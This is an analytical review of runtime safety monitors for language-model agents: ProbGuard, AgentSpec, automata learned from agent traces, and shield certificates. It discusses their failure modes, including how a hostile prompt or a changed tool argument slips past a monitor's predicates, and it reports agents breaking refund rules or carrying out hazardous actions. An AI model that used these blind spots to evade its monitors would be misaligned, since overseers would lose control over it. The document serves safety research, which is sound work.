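Every guarantee also depends on the checker. In the experiments on explosives and Wi-Fi, Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains any of three chosen terms, so a refusal that mentions one of them would count. BEAVER's toxicity test uses Detoxify, a neural classifier, and counts an answer as toxic if any prefix scores at least 0.5. This makes the property prefix-closed, but an answer can fail because of an opening that looks harmless once the sentence is complete. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 raised the number of prompts certified as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 201 to 243.

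A service that has a reliable checker can apply it to the answer as the model writes it. If later tokens cannot undo a violation, the service can check after each token and stop at the first violation. This catches every violation the checker recognises and requires no token probabilities or extra runs of the language model. Exploring the tree is more useful before release, when a developer wants to compare models or sampling settings.

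A bound also applies only to the prompt it was computed for, because each prompt produces its own tree with its own probabilities. An attacker can try many changes to a prompt, including replacing a single word. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male terms significantly more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

Suresh and colleagues draw their 300 prompts at random from a defined collection to estimate how much of it is risky. BEAVER certified 153 of the privacy prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, so with 95% confidence, between 45% and 57% of the collection is risky. The same calculation for the coding test gives 29% to 40%, but this counts only prompts that BEAVER can certify, and BEAVER left almost half undecided. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also measures risk over a chosen distribution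 of prompts, and searches that distribution for the most severe behaviour.

The trees never merge two different texts into one state, so information from one tree cannot be reused in another. ProbGuard, which predicts violations by agents, instead learns a single Markov chain from many runs.

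## ProbGuard: predicting an agent's violations from a learned Markov chain

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless on their own and involve no harmful text. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that picks up a metal knife, puts it in a microwave and switches the microwave on.

A monitor for such an agent can model the agent's behaviour instead of the network behind it. It then needs only a few predicates, such as whether the knife is in the microwave, and doesn't need hidden states or token probabilities.

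Wang and Sun learn a Markov chain from logs of an agent's earlier runs. At each step of a new run, the monitor uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will later reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes if that probability is too high. A revised version from 2026 calls the method ProbGuard. (The developer hxz-sec, in *ProbGuard*, uses the same name for a different monitor, which predicts unsafe text from a model's early next-token probabilities.)

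### AgentSpec's hand-written rules

ProbGuard extends *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), an earlier system from the same group. *AgentSpec* introduces a small language for safety rules, each with a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, if an agent with access to a bank account tries to make a transfer (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the system might ask the user for confirmation (the response). It can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or tell the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec checks each action before the agent carries it out.

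In a simulated home, an agent without rules carried out hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With twelve rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which allowed the agent to pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 risky scenarios. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so these results show that rules can cover hazards someone has already described.

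The results were less clear for an agent that runs Python code. In response to risky instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which fits their counts if we exclude two categories where the agent had not written the requested bug. They inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless.

Writing rules takes work, so they also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules flagged 87% of risky programs that the model had not seen and prevented five of eight traffic violations. In the home, the rules caught 71% of the hazards. One rule banned pouring altogether, and another let the agent heat a kettle full of wine.

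### Reacting and predicting

AgentSpec is mostly reactive, because its rules usually respond to the action that would cause the harm. That is often enough. For example, a rule can stop the agent from switching on the microwave if there is a fork inside.

A reactive rule fails when the software cannot block the last step before a violation. No rule can prevent a collision once a car is too close and moving too fast to stop, so a useful rule has to respond to an earlier warning sign. Experts can write such rules by hand. For example, AgentSpec's driving rule increases the distances for following, yielding and overtaking whenever the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away, but someone had to know that 10 metres was the right threshold. ProbGuard is meant to learn from past runs which situations tend to lead to violations.

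Predicting a violation also gives the agent more ways to recover. An agent warned as soon as the fork is in the microwave can take it out and carry on with something else.

### A fork in a microwave

In the 2025 version's worked example, the unsafe state is a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. Two predicates, whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on, give four abstract states, and a fifth marks the end of the task. The program converts each logged run into a sequence of these states and counts the moves between them. One move out of the starting state has an estimated probability of 31/184, or about 17%.

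As for any Markov chain, solving a system of linear equations, one per state, then gives the risk of ever reaching the unsafe state. The probability of staying safe is 1 minus this risk. Suppose the user requires this probability to be at least 0.95.

| Situation | Risk of reaching the unsafe state | Probability of staying safe | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.04 | 0.96 | None |
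| Fork inside, microwave off | 0.34 | 0.66 | Intervenes |

ProbGuard can stop the agent, ask the user or re-prompt the language model. The re-prompt gives the current state and why the monitor flagged it as risky, and asks the model to find a safer way to continue.

Solving the equations with a standard model-checking program took about 430 milliseconds per decision. But the chain does not change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the risk of every state in advance and look it up. This reduced the time per decision to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains, 13 milliseconds for chains with 8 states and 29 milliseconds for chains with 16. Checking AgentSpec's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Both the lookup and AgentSpec's check are fast compared with a household run, which lasted about ten seconds on average in AgentSpec's tests.

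Each predicate doubles the number of possible states, so a monitor of this kind has to use few predicates. ProbGuard takes its predicates from the safety rule, and developers can exclude combinations of predicate values that make no sense.

### Transitions missing from the logs

Accidents are rare, so the logs may not contain a single move into the unsafe state. Plain counting would then give that move a probability of 0, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. ProbGuard avoids this with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number α to the count of every valid transition:

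P(x → y) = (moves from x to y + α) / (all moves out of x + kα),

where k is the number of states that can validly follow x.

The choice of α can matter more than the data. Suppose the agent has left some state nine times, finishing safely each time, and the only other valid next state is the unsafe one. With α = 1, the estimated risk is 1/11, or about 0.09, enough to trigger an intervention under a 0.95 safety requirement. With α = 0.1, it is 0.1/9.2, or about 0.01, and the monitor does not intervene. Some safety certificates avoid this choice by using worst-case assumptions about transitions missing from the logs.

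Developers also have to state which transitions are valid. A smashed glass cannot become whole again, for example, so smoothing should give that transition zero probability. But the published algorithm also ignores logged transitions marked invalid. If a developer wrongly rules out a transition that leads to an accident, the chain will omit it however often it occurs in the logs.

### Safety and task completion in the home

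In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, controlled a simulated robot. In this table, the risk limit is the estimated risk above which ProbGuard intervenes.

| Monitor | Risk limit | Unsafe runs | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, stopping the agent | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, stopping the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
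| ProbGuard, stopping the agent | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, re-prompting the agent | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents almost all unsafe runs, but it also prevents the agent from doing most of its work. Re-prompting is a more reasonable compromise. With it, the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks, compared with 59.38% without a monitor. Wang and Sun describe this as maintaining 80.4% task completion, which is the ratio of the two rates.

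Some of the drop in completions is desirable. One of the tasks is to heat a fork inside the microwave, which a good monitor should prevent. The share of runs that complete the task safely would be a more useful measure. It can't be calculated exactly from the table, because a run can complete its task and also be unsafe, but the table does give bounds. Without a monitor, 59.38% of runs completed the task and only 40.63% were unsafe, so at least 18.75% completed it safely. With the strictest setting, at most 10.42% did. Strict stopping therefore prevented the agent from completing some tasks that it would have completed safely.

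AgentSpec did surprisingly well. It halved the number of unsafe runs without reducing completion, and it beat ProbGuard's stopping mode on both measures at risk limits of 0.5 and 0.7. Re-prompting was 5.7 percentage points safer than AgentSpec, but its completion rate was 11.6 points lower. By the same reasoning as above, at least 39.6% of AgentSpec's runs completed the task safely, while the share for re-prompting is between 33.7% and 47.74%, so either method could be better on this measure.

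AgentSpec still let through far more hazards here than the 0% in its own tests, most likely because its rules fitted these tasks less well. ProbGuard is supposed to fix this weakness of hand-written rules. Wang and Sun cite two other advantages of ProbGuard. It can derive its safety requirement automatically from a benchmark's description of the unsafe state, so nobody has to write a rule. It also used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec because it stops a bad run sooner.

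At the same risk limit of 0.1, re-prompting leads to unsafe runs 11.5 percentage points more often than stopping does. Both use the same chain, so the gap comes mostly from what happens after an alarm. A re-prompted agent may go ahead anyway, while a stopped agent can do no more harm. The chain is also less reliable after a re-prompt, because it describes how the agent behaves when nobody interrupts it, and the agent now has a warning in its context window.

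### Warning times and false alarms on the road

The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's open-source software for self-driving cars, in simulated traffic, with no language model involved. The predicates come from traffic laws and include whether the light ahead is yellow, whether the car is near a stop line and whether its speed is below 0.5 km/h. Some laws also set time limits, which a plain Markov chain cannot express, so the program checks the last 100 time frames and adds a predicate for whether the car has already broken the law.

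ProbGuard predicted violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but in the 2026 version, the threshold that gave this much warning also flagged every safe run. The threshold with no false alarms gave at most 15.84 seconds of warning.

If false alarms don't count, a monitor can give the longest possible warning by raising an alarm at the start of every run. The 38.66 seconds may therefore reflect how long that run lasted more than how well the chain predicts. Even 15.84 seconds is only the best case, and other violations had less warning.

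The estimates for one scenario in the 2025 version show how this happens. The car is turning left at a junction, and a vehicle with priority may be coming the other way.

| State of the car | Estimated risk of a collision |
|---|---|
| No priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, speed below 0.5 km/h | 47.15% |
| No priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, speed above 0.5 km/h | 41.58% |
| Priority vehicle ahead, speed above 0.5 km/h | 56.78% |

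With a risk limit of 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm in all three states, even when the car is almost stationary with nothing in front of it. With a limit of 0.5, it does so only when a priority vehicle is ahead. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 shortened the warning before the collision in this scenario from 23.87 seconds to 1.76 seconds. Most of the longer warning therefore came from an alarm that did not depend on whether another vehicle was coming.

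A limit of 0.7 was too high to be very useful. In the 2025 tests, it triggered a warning in only one of seven scenarios, 0.35 seconds before the collision.

It also seems odd that the car is at greater risk when it is almost stationary than when it is moving. Wang and Sun suggest that this may be due to objects the car can't see. The difference could also be noise, since six percentage points can easily arise by chance in a small number of runs. Or the state may merge different situations, such as a car waiting safely and one stopped in the middle of the junction.

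The estimated risks are all high because earlier tests had found violations in these scenarios. The estimates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where the same chain would raise far too many alarms. The driving tests also measured only whether the monitor could predict a violation, not whether an intervention would have prevented it.

### How many runs a guarantee requires

ProbGuard's PAC analysis shows that if the logs contain enough runs, the risk calculated from the learned chain is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem depends on a stopping rule that requires the developer to keep collecting runs until there is enough data for every state.

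The experiments did not meet this condition. Each chain was learned from 30 runs, while the bounds require between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving domain and between 530 and 100,000 in the household domain.

A simpler problem gives a sense of what 30 runs can show. To estimate a single probability to within ε from independent runs, a standard bound requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 185 runs, the same as the lowest driving figure. With 30 runs, it guarantees accuracy only to within about 0.25. An estimated risk of 0.34 could then mean a true risk anywhere from 0.09 to 0.59, too wide a range for choosing between limits of 0.1 and 0.5.

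Learning a whole chain is harder, because every state needs its own data. Wang and Sun give the example of a ten-state chain with an allowed error of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%. In one state, the most likely next move has a probability of 0.2, and the developer needs about 1,090 recorded departures from that state. If the agent enters it in only one run out of 100, collecting them takes roughly 109,000 runs. This is a serious problem for safety, because the states just before an accident tend to be rare.

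### The conditioning number

Small errors in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the calculated risk. Suppose that at each step, an agent has a probability of 0.01 of causing an accident, 0.01 of finishing safely and 0.98 of staying in the same state. Its risk of eventually causing an accident is 0.5, since the two endings are equally likely. If the learned chain has probabilities of 0.005, 0.015 and 0.98 instead, the first two are each off by half a percentage point, but the calculated risk is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, which is off by 25 percentage points.

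Small errors have such a large effect because the agent stays in the undecided state for a long time, 50 steps on average. The conditioning number measures this sensitivity. It is a number of steps divided by the probability that the outcome is settled within that many steps, starting from the undecided state where this probability is lowest. In the example, the probability is 0.02 for one step, so the conditioning number is 1/0.02 = 50.

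The error in the calculated risk is at most the conditioning number times the total error in a state's transition probabilities. Here the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25, so it is not especially loose.

It requires a very large amount of data, though. To keep the final error small, the developer has to make the transition probabilities more accurate by the same factor, and the amount of data grows with the square of the accuracy. The stronger bound, which covers many properties of the chain at once, requires (1.1 × B)² times as many departures from each state, where B is the conditioning number and 1.1 allows for the error that smoothing adds. With B = 50, the number of departures increases by a factor of 3,025, from 1,090 to about 3.3 million.

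The conditioning number makes the stronger bound impractical for driving. A car can stay in the same abstract state for many frames, for instance while waiting at a light or driving down an empty road. If the log has an entry for every frame, nearly all recorded moves lead from a state back to itself, as in the example.

### Problems that more runs do not solve

The PAC bound covers only sampling error, meaning the difference between the learned chain and the true chain over the same abstract states. It assumes that such a chain exists and that its states are well chosen.

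The predicates can be wrong in simple ways. For the microwave rule, ProbGuard tracks only forks and microwaves. If the agent puts a metal spoon in the microwave and turns it on, no fork predicate becomes true, and the monitor still classifies the agent as safe. Building the states from the logs instead of from an expert's list can reveal distinctions the expert overlooked, but not hazards that never occurred in the logs.

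Predicates can also merge situations that carry different risks. An agent told to heat the fork and an agent told to clean the microwave may both reach the state in which the fork is inside and the microwave is off, but the first is much more likely to switch the microwave on. Wang and Sun therefore learn a separate chain for each task or environment. This makes the Markov assumption more plausible, but every new task then needs its own set of runs, and an assistant that takes any instruction a user types would meet new tasks all the time. Wang and Sun suggest combining the chains into a Markov decision process, a model that also includes choices, with the task as one of the choices.

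Even for a single task, the Markov assumption is doubtful, because the language model can act on anything earlier in its context window. An agent that has just failed to open the microwave may behave differently from one that has just arrived in the kitchen, although both are in the same abstract state. The 2025 version argues that starting each run afresh makes the data close to independent, which is reasonable for different runs but doesn't remove the dependence between steps of the same run.

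An attacker can make the agent behave nothing like it did in the logs. Suppose a hostile message tells the agent to put the fork in the microwave and switch it on. In the starting state, the monitor still calculates a risk of 0.04, because the predicates don't include what the agent has read. It intervenes only once the fork is inside, when its estimate is 0.34. That is far below the true risk but above the limit, so the intervention may still be early enough. But if the agent can go from a state that was safe in the logs to an unsafe one in a single step, the monitor gives no warning. Like other PAC guarantees, ProbGuard's bound does not cover such an attack.

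Neither the household nor the driving tests included such an attacker. In the 2025 version, Wang and Sun left out AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hostile instructions to attack agents with access to accounts such as email and banking. They argued that its fixed tasks and predictable tools leave less to chance than a home or a road does, which would make violations easier to predict. That may be true of the tools, but the attacker chooses the instructions, and ordinary runs can't show how likely an attacker is to choose a given instruction.

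## State machines built from the logs of tool-using agents

Someone has to choose ProbGuard's predicates for each new domain. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, released in August 2026, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues avoid this work by using only the names of an agent's actions. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Holistic AI, a company that also provided the computing resources.

### Building the machine

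The program first replaces each message in a log with an activity name. For a tool call this is usually the tool's name, and for other messages it is a label such as "user text". For SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software bugs, Cho and colleagues sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories, such as "search" and "edit". Combining these categories with the message type gave 24 activities. Choosing the names takes some knowledge of the domain. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) inspected actions to categorise them, then looked for recurring sequences in 120 runs of three agents.

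The program then puts the activity sequences into a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a log. If several logs read "user, search, edit, search, execute", they share a chain of six nodes, counting the root. The agent reaches two of these nodes by searching, once before the edit and once after.

Next, the program merges all nodes reached by the same activity. The two search nodes become a single state with transitions to "edit" and "execute". Since "edit" leads back to "search", the chain now contains a loop. The five remaining states are the start, "user", "search", "edit" and "execute".

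Finally, the program deletes every transition that occurs only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The merged machine accepts sequences that are in none of the logs, such as searching and then executing without editing anything, or repeating the loop a hundred times. The same generalization lets it accept new logs, which rarely repeat an old one exactly.

### One state per activity

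Grouping every node except the root by its last activity always gives the machine one state per activity plus a start state. SWE-agent has 24 activities, so its machine has 25 states.

The machine is therefore a table of which activities can follow which, and a program could build it without a prefix tree by listing adjacent pairs of activities. Researchers in process mining, the analysis of event logs from business software, call this table a directly-follows graph. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is classical. Adding a probability to each transition turns the table into a Markov chain whose state is the most recent activity.

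A machine whose state records only the last activity cannot enforce a rule such as "send no email after reading a private file". Suppose some logs contain "read private file, read public file, finish" and others contain "read public file, send email". The merged machine also accepts "read private file, read public file, send email", because each adjacent pair appears in the logs. A hand-written automaton with an "exposed" state would catch this violation.

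Cho and colleagues measured how much earlier activities help predict the next one. In SWE-agent's logs, the uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 bits given the last activity, 0.80 bits given the last two and 0.79 bits given the last three. The last activity therefore provides about 80% of the information that the last three provide together, so the Markov assumption is a fair approximation here but not exactly true.

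### What positive examples can teach

An agent's logs contain only positive examples, which are things the agent did, and no examples of what it could never do. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner can identify a language from positive examples alone. The learner sees the language's strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. It guesses the language after each string, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct guess.

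Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. The regular languages form such a class.

For example, suppose an agent's logs show it retrying a failed command once, twice and three times. Its software may allow at most three retries, or any number. If the learner guesses "no limit" and the limit is three, no log will reveal the mistake. If it always guesses the largest number seen so far and there is no limit, it will never stop changing its guess. Gold's proof shows that every other strategy also fails, because someone can order the examples so that the learner never settles. Negative examples solve the problem because the learner can guess "no limit" until it learns that some number of retries is impossible.

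Cho and colleagues therefore claim to recover only which activities followed which in the logs, not the process that produced the logs. These ordered pairs can be learned because 24 activities allow at most 576 of them, and new logs can only add to the list of pairs seen, so the list must eventually stop growing. *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages* (2018) makes the same argument for any language defined by the short segments its strings may contain.

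Gold's theorem leaves open the possibility of learning more than adjacent pairs from logs. It requires a learner to succeed for every order of presentation, "no matter how bizarre or misleading" (*Unsupervised Language Acquisition*), but real logs are not chosen to mislead. Richer logs can also help. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) proves that annotating strings with a small set of extra tokens can make identification possible.

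### How many logs the machine needs

If the logs are independent and each of r transitions appears in at least a fraction p of them, the chance of missing any transition is at most δ after

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

logs. SWE-agent's machine has 51 transitions. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 logs.

This calculation requires each transition to appear at least once, but the program usually deletes transitions that appear only once. Requiring at least two appearances raises the number to about 920.

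If a transition that leads to an accident appears in only one log in 10,000, the original formula requires about 69,000 logs. If an accident has happened only once, the program will probably delete the transition that led to it. The machine allows more than the logs contain, but it can lack transitions that the agent can make, so it is not an over-approximation of the agent.

### What replay fitness measures

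Cho and colleagues built state machines for twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop software and customer service. The machines had between 7 and 43 states. Their average replay fitness, the share of a log's activities that the machine can follow, was at least 0.997 on logs held back for testing.

EDSM, an older algorithm that needs negative examples, merged all its states into one and got a perfect fitness score of 1.000 because the resulting machine accepts everything. RPNI, which also needs negative examples, merged very few states and produced machines with between 382 and 63,897 states. Alergia, which needs only positive examples and merges states with statistically similar futures, matched the new method's fitness, but its machines had up to six times as many states.

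Fitness therefore has to be read together with the machine's rejection rate. The new machines rejected at least 99.9% of logs whose activities had been shuffled, but this is an easy test because a shuffled log contains many unusual pairs and one is enough for rejection. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When Cho and colleagues deleted one activity from each log, the machines rejected 61% to 98% of the altered logs, depending on the dataset. The lowest rate was for telecom customer service, where 39% of the altered logs still replayed perfectly, so an agent that skipped a check could also go unnoticed.

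Fitness is also no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of about 0.50. This is unsurprising, since the program builds the machine from both kinds of run.

### One machine for four language models

The customer-service logs come from the benchmark tau2-bench, on which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same tasks. A single state machine built from all four models' logs replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness, the software around the model, shapes the structure of an agent's behaviour more than the model does.

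The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the machine contains the transitions of all four models by construction. Machines built from one model's logs provide better evidence. They replayed the other models' runs with an average fitness of 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the four models mostly use the same transitions. But these tests varied only the model. Comparing the model's influence with the harness's would also require running the same model in different harnesses.

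The result also means that an operator cannot use the machine's structure to tell the models apart, because nearly every step would still replay if one model were swapped for another. The models differ more in how often they take each transition and in how they fail. Failure predictors averaged an AUROC of 0.877 on the model they were trained on and 0.786 on the others.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 models across 50 harnesses, using a statistical model to remove the effects of task and harness. Of 318 measures of behaviour and language, 79 still distinguished models consistently across tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models most likely to state a plan at almost every step, while GPT-5.1 was among the least likely. The two sets of results are compatible because the harness can limit which actions may follow a given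 action, while the model determines how often it takes each one and what it writes.

### Predicting failure

To predict whether a run will fail, Cho and colleagues replay it through the machine and compute features for each state, including how often the agent visits it, how long the agent's messages are there, and how many errors occur. They also measure surprise, which is −log₂ of an activity's probability, so an activity with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. A classifier uses all these features to make the prediction.

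Nine datasets had usable outcome labels. Cho and colleagues built a version of ProbGuard for comparison on five of them, and the last column shows its results.

| Dataset | Agent's work | States | AUROC | AUROC, ProbGuard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 43 | 0.941 | 0.709 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 25 | 0.903 | – |
| ATBench | Varied tasks, labelled for safety | 15 | 0.894 | – |
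| AgentNet | Desktop software | 25 | 0.890 | – |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 18 | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 25 | 0.799 | 0.683 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 19 | 0.779 | 0.566 |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 27 | 0.774 | – |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic tasks | 10 | 0.703 | 0.525 |

The best result is very good, but the median is 0.864 and three of the nine are below 0.78.

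It is unclear how much the state machine contributes. A state is the last activity, so the error rate in the "edit" state is the share of edits that produced errors, which a program can compute without a state machine. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier reached 0.793 using only the sequence of activities and 0.813 using the features for each state. The small gain could come entirely from the message lengths and error counts, which the activity sequence does not include.

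Some of the information also comes too late for a monitor to use. One of the strongest signs of success on SWE-agent is that the run ends with the agent submitting its work. When Cho and colleagues gave a simpler classifier only the first half of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.726.

### Stopping runs early

Cho and colleagues also tested a monitor that stops an agent when it keeps returning to the same states. Its main rule uses the cycle rate, which measures how repetitive the run is. The table gives results for SWE-agent, which fails in 84.3% of its runs.

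| Rule | Failed runs caught | Alarms that were right | Average point in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate above 0.778, plus a rule on the number of different states | 95.5% | 85.9% | 32% |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 63% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 59% |
| Stop every run | 100% | 84.3% | – |

The first rule saves a lot of computation, but its alarms are hardly more accurate than stopping every run. Judging from the percentages, it would also stop about 84% of the runs that would have succeeded. Cho and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the two accuracy columns, of 0.904 for the rule and 0.914 for stopping every run.

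The stricter rules are more useful. Stopping runs with a cycle rate above 0.917 would catch over a third of the failures and stop only about 10% of the successful runs. But such rules do not transfer to every kind of agent. Failed runs on SWE-agent contain about twice as many loops as successful ones, whereas on WebArena the successful runs contain more.

### The comparison with ProbGuard

ProbGuard had the lower AUROC on all five shared datasets, averaging 0.641 against 0.817. Cho and colleagues tried 20 settings for it on each dataset and kept the best. But they had no predicates for these logs, and ProbGuard relies on predicates to define what is dangerous. They instead used the last activity as the state and treated the activities most typical of failed runs as "unsafe".

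A likely reason for the gap is that the paper's own classifier used message lengths and error rates as well as activities, while the ProbGuard version had to reduce each run to a single risk based on activities alone. The paper suggests instead that ProbGuard's states had too few visits for reliable estimates, but that cannot explain the gap, because both methods had one state per activity and learned from the same logs.

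### Failure and harm

An agent can fail at a task without doing harm, or complete it in a harmful way. Only ATBench labels runs as safe or unsafe, and the AUROC of 0.894 there is encouraging. However, a classifier that used only activity counts scored 0.553 on ATBench, and another scored 0.703 using the length and variety of each run and how transitions differ between safe and unsafe runs. Some of the difference may be because these classifiers were simpler, but the order of activities alone seems to provide little information about safety.

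A state machine built from activity names can miss an attack because the names leave out the arguments of each tool call. If an attacker changes only the recipient of a refund, the sequence of names stays the same and the machine replays it perfectly. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the arguments in a graph that links each tool call to its inputs and outputs. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) also mines a workflow from agents' logs, but separates good runs from bad ones by clustering the text of their answers.

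Independent work from the University of Liverpool supports using the full record. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to warn of failure from the complete text of each step, including arguments and results. Its average AUPRC was 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, than that of a network that used only tool names and statuses. AUPRC measures how well a detector ranks failing runs above others.

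They then built state machines from the same data by merging histories that had similar risks of failure, rather than histories that ended with the same activity. These machines averaged between 5 and 32 states and kept about 91% of the network's AUPRC. Merging still hid important differences in risk. In one state, the average risk of failure within three steps was 0.138. A rule requiring the agent to read data between any two changes split this state into three. The risk was 0.098 where the agent had complied, 0.158 where it still had to read, and 0.308 where it had broken the rule.

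Huang and colleagues also checked 359 retail runs from tau2-bench against five rules, such as issuing refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, and six of those broke the refund rule. Of the 94 failed runs, 75 broke none. Even a perfect predictor of task failure would therefore have missed the 21 successful runs that broke a rule and raised alarms about 75 runs that followed all five.

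The state machine built by Huang and colleagues can also contain paths that no agent took, because merging states joins parts of different runs. They therefore confirmed each violation in the original log before counting it. The verdicts depend on the hand-written rules and the full tool calls, while the learned machine adds an estimate of the risk of failure and shows where violations occur.

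## A safety certificate that holds for any model behind the filter

ProbGuard's Markov chains and the state machines built from activity names both describe how a particular agent behaves, so they can become outdated when the operator installs a new language model or an attacker makes the agent do something new. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead estimate only how the environment responds to tool calls. They assume the language model may choose any permitted action, and calculate the highest risk that its choices could create.

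To keep that risk low, they put a shield between the agent and its tools. The shield is a table that lists the permitted actions in each abstract state. One action, HALT, is always permitted. It ends the task and hands control to a person.

### What the certificate assumes

As in ProbGuard, an engineer chooses predicates whose values define the abstract state. The model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, but it assigns no probabilities to the actions. The certificate depends on four assumptions.

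- The environment is Markov. The abstract state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier.
- Harm is permanent. A run that has entered an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- Stopping is safe. HALT ends the run without harm from any state that is not already unsafe.
- The environment doesn't care who is acting. A file system handles a delete command in the same way whichever model issued it.

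The assumption that harm is permanent can mostly be met by definition, since a predicate can record that a destructive call has happened. The assumption that stopping is safe is reasonable for many office tasks, but not for a car on a motorway or a half-finished database migration. A website that shows different pages to one company's agent would break the last assumption.

The Markov assumption is weaker here than in ProbGuard. It requires the environment's response to depend only on the predicates and the action, but the language model can use everything in its context window to choose that action. The assumption fails if the response also depends on history that the predicates don't record, for example when a service locks an account after three failed logins and no predicate counts the failures.

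The engineer must also list every abstract state that each action could lead to. Listing too many makes the certificate looser but keeps it valid, while omitting a possible state breaks the guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) objects that a shield needs a model of the environment and a checkable safety requirement, and that language-model agents typically have neither. Baheri and Wei learn the probabilities from logs, but somebody still has to supply the predicates, the unsafe states and the lists of possible outcomes.

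### The uncertainty around each estimate

For each pair of state and action, called a row, the program counts how often each outcome followed. It then surrounds the estimated probabilities with a confidence set that contains every distribution close enough to them. "Close enough" means that the differences between the two distributions, added up over all outcomes, come to at most

β = √[(2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R/δ)],

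where n is the number of samples, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of rows and δ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth.

Suppose an action has 3 possible outcomes, there are 96 rows, the logs contain 4,000 samples of this row, and δ is 0.05. The logarithm is ln(6 × 96/0.05), or about 9.35, so β is √(2 × 9.35/4,000), or about 0.068. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes the probabilities of both, so at most 0.034 can move within this radius.

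The formula assumes a fixed number of samples, but in an agent's logs the number of visits to a row depends on what happened earlier. For example, if the agent retries an action until it works, the number of tries depends on the results being averaged. Baheri and Wei therefore choose n for each row before looking at any data and use only the first n visits. If a row has fewer than n visits, the program ignores the row's data and treats every distribution over the listed outcomes as possible, which can make the shield stricter but does not invalidate the certificate.

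A company with old logs may already know how often each row occurs, so it can't choose n in advance. In that case, Baheri and Wei suggest holding back some of the data or using confidence bounds that remain valid however many samples arrive.

### Robust value iteration

The program calculates the risk backwards from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. With k steps left, the bound for any other state x, apart from the stopped state, is

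V_k(x) = max over permitted actions a, and over distributions q in the confidence set for (x, a), of Σ_y q(y) V_{k−1}(y).

The bound therefore assumes the most harmful permitted action and the most harmful probabilities consistent with the data, and it is computed by robust value iteration.

Suppose the agent can write to a file, with three possible outcomes whose estimated probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. They lead to states with risks of 0, 0.1 and 1 over the remaining steps, so the estimated risk of writing is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.028. The worst distribution within the radius of 0.068 moves 0.034 of the probability from the harmless outcome to the unsafe one, which raises the risk to 0.062. If the logs had too few samples of this action, the program would put all the probability on the unsafe outcome, and the risk would be 1.

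If the agent could also read the file at a risk of 0.01, the state's risk would still be 0.062, because the agent might choose to write. Forbidding the write would lower the state's risk to 0.01.

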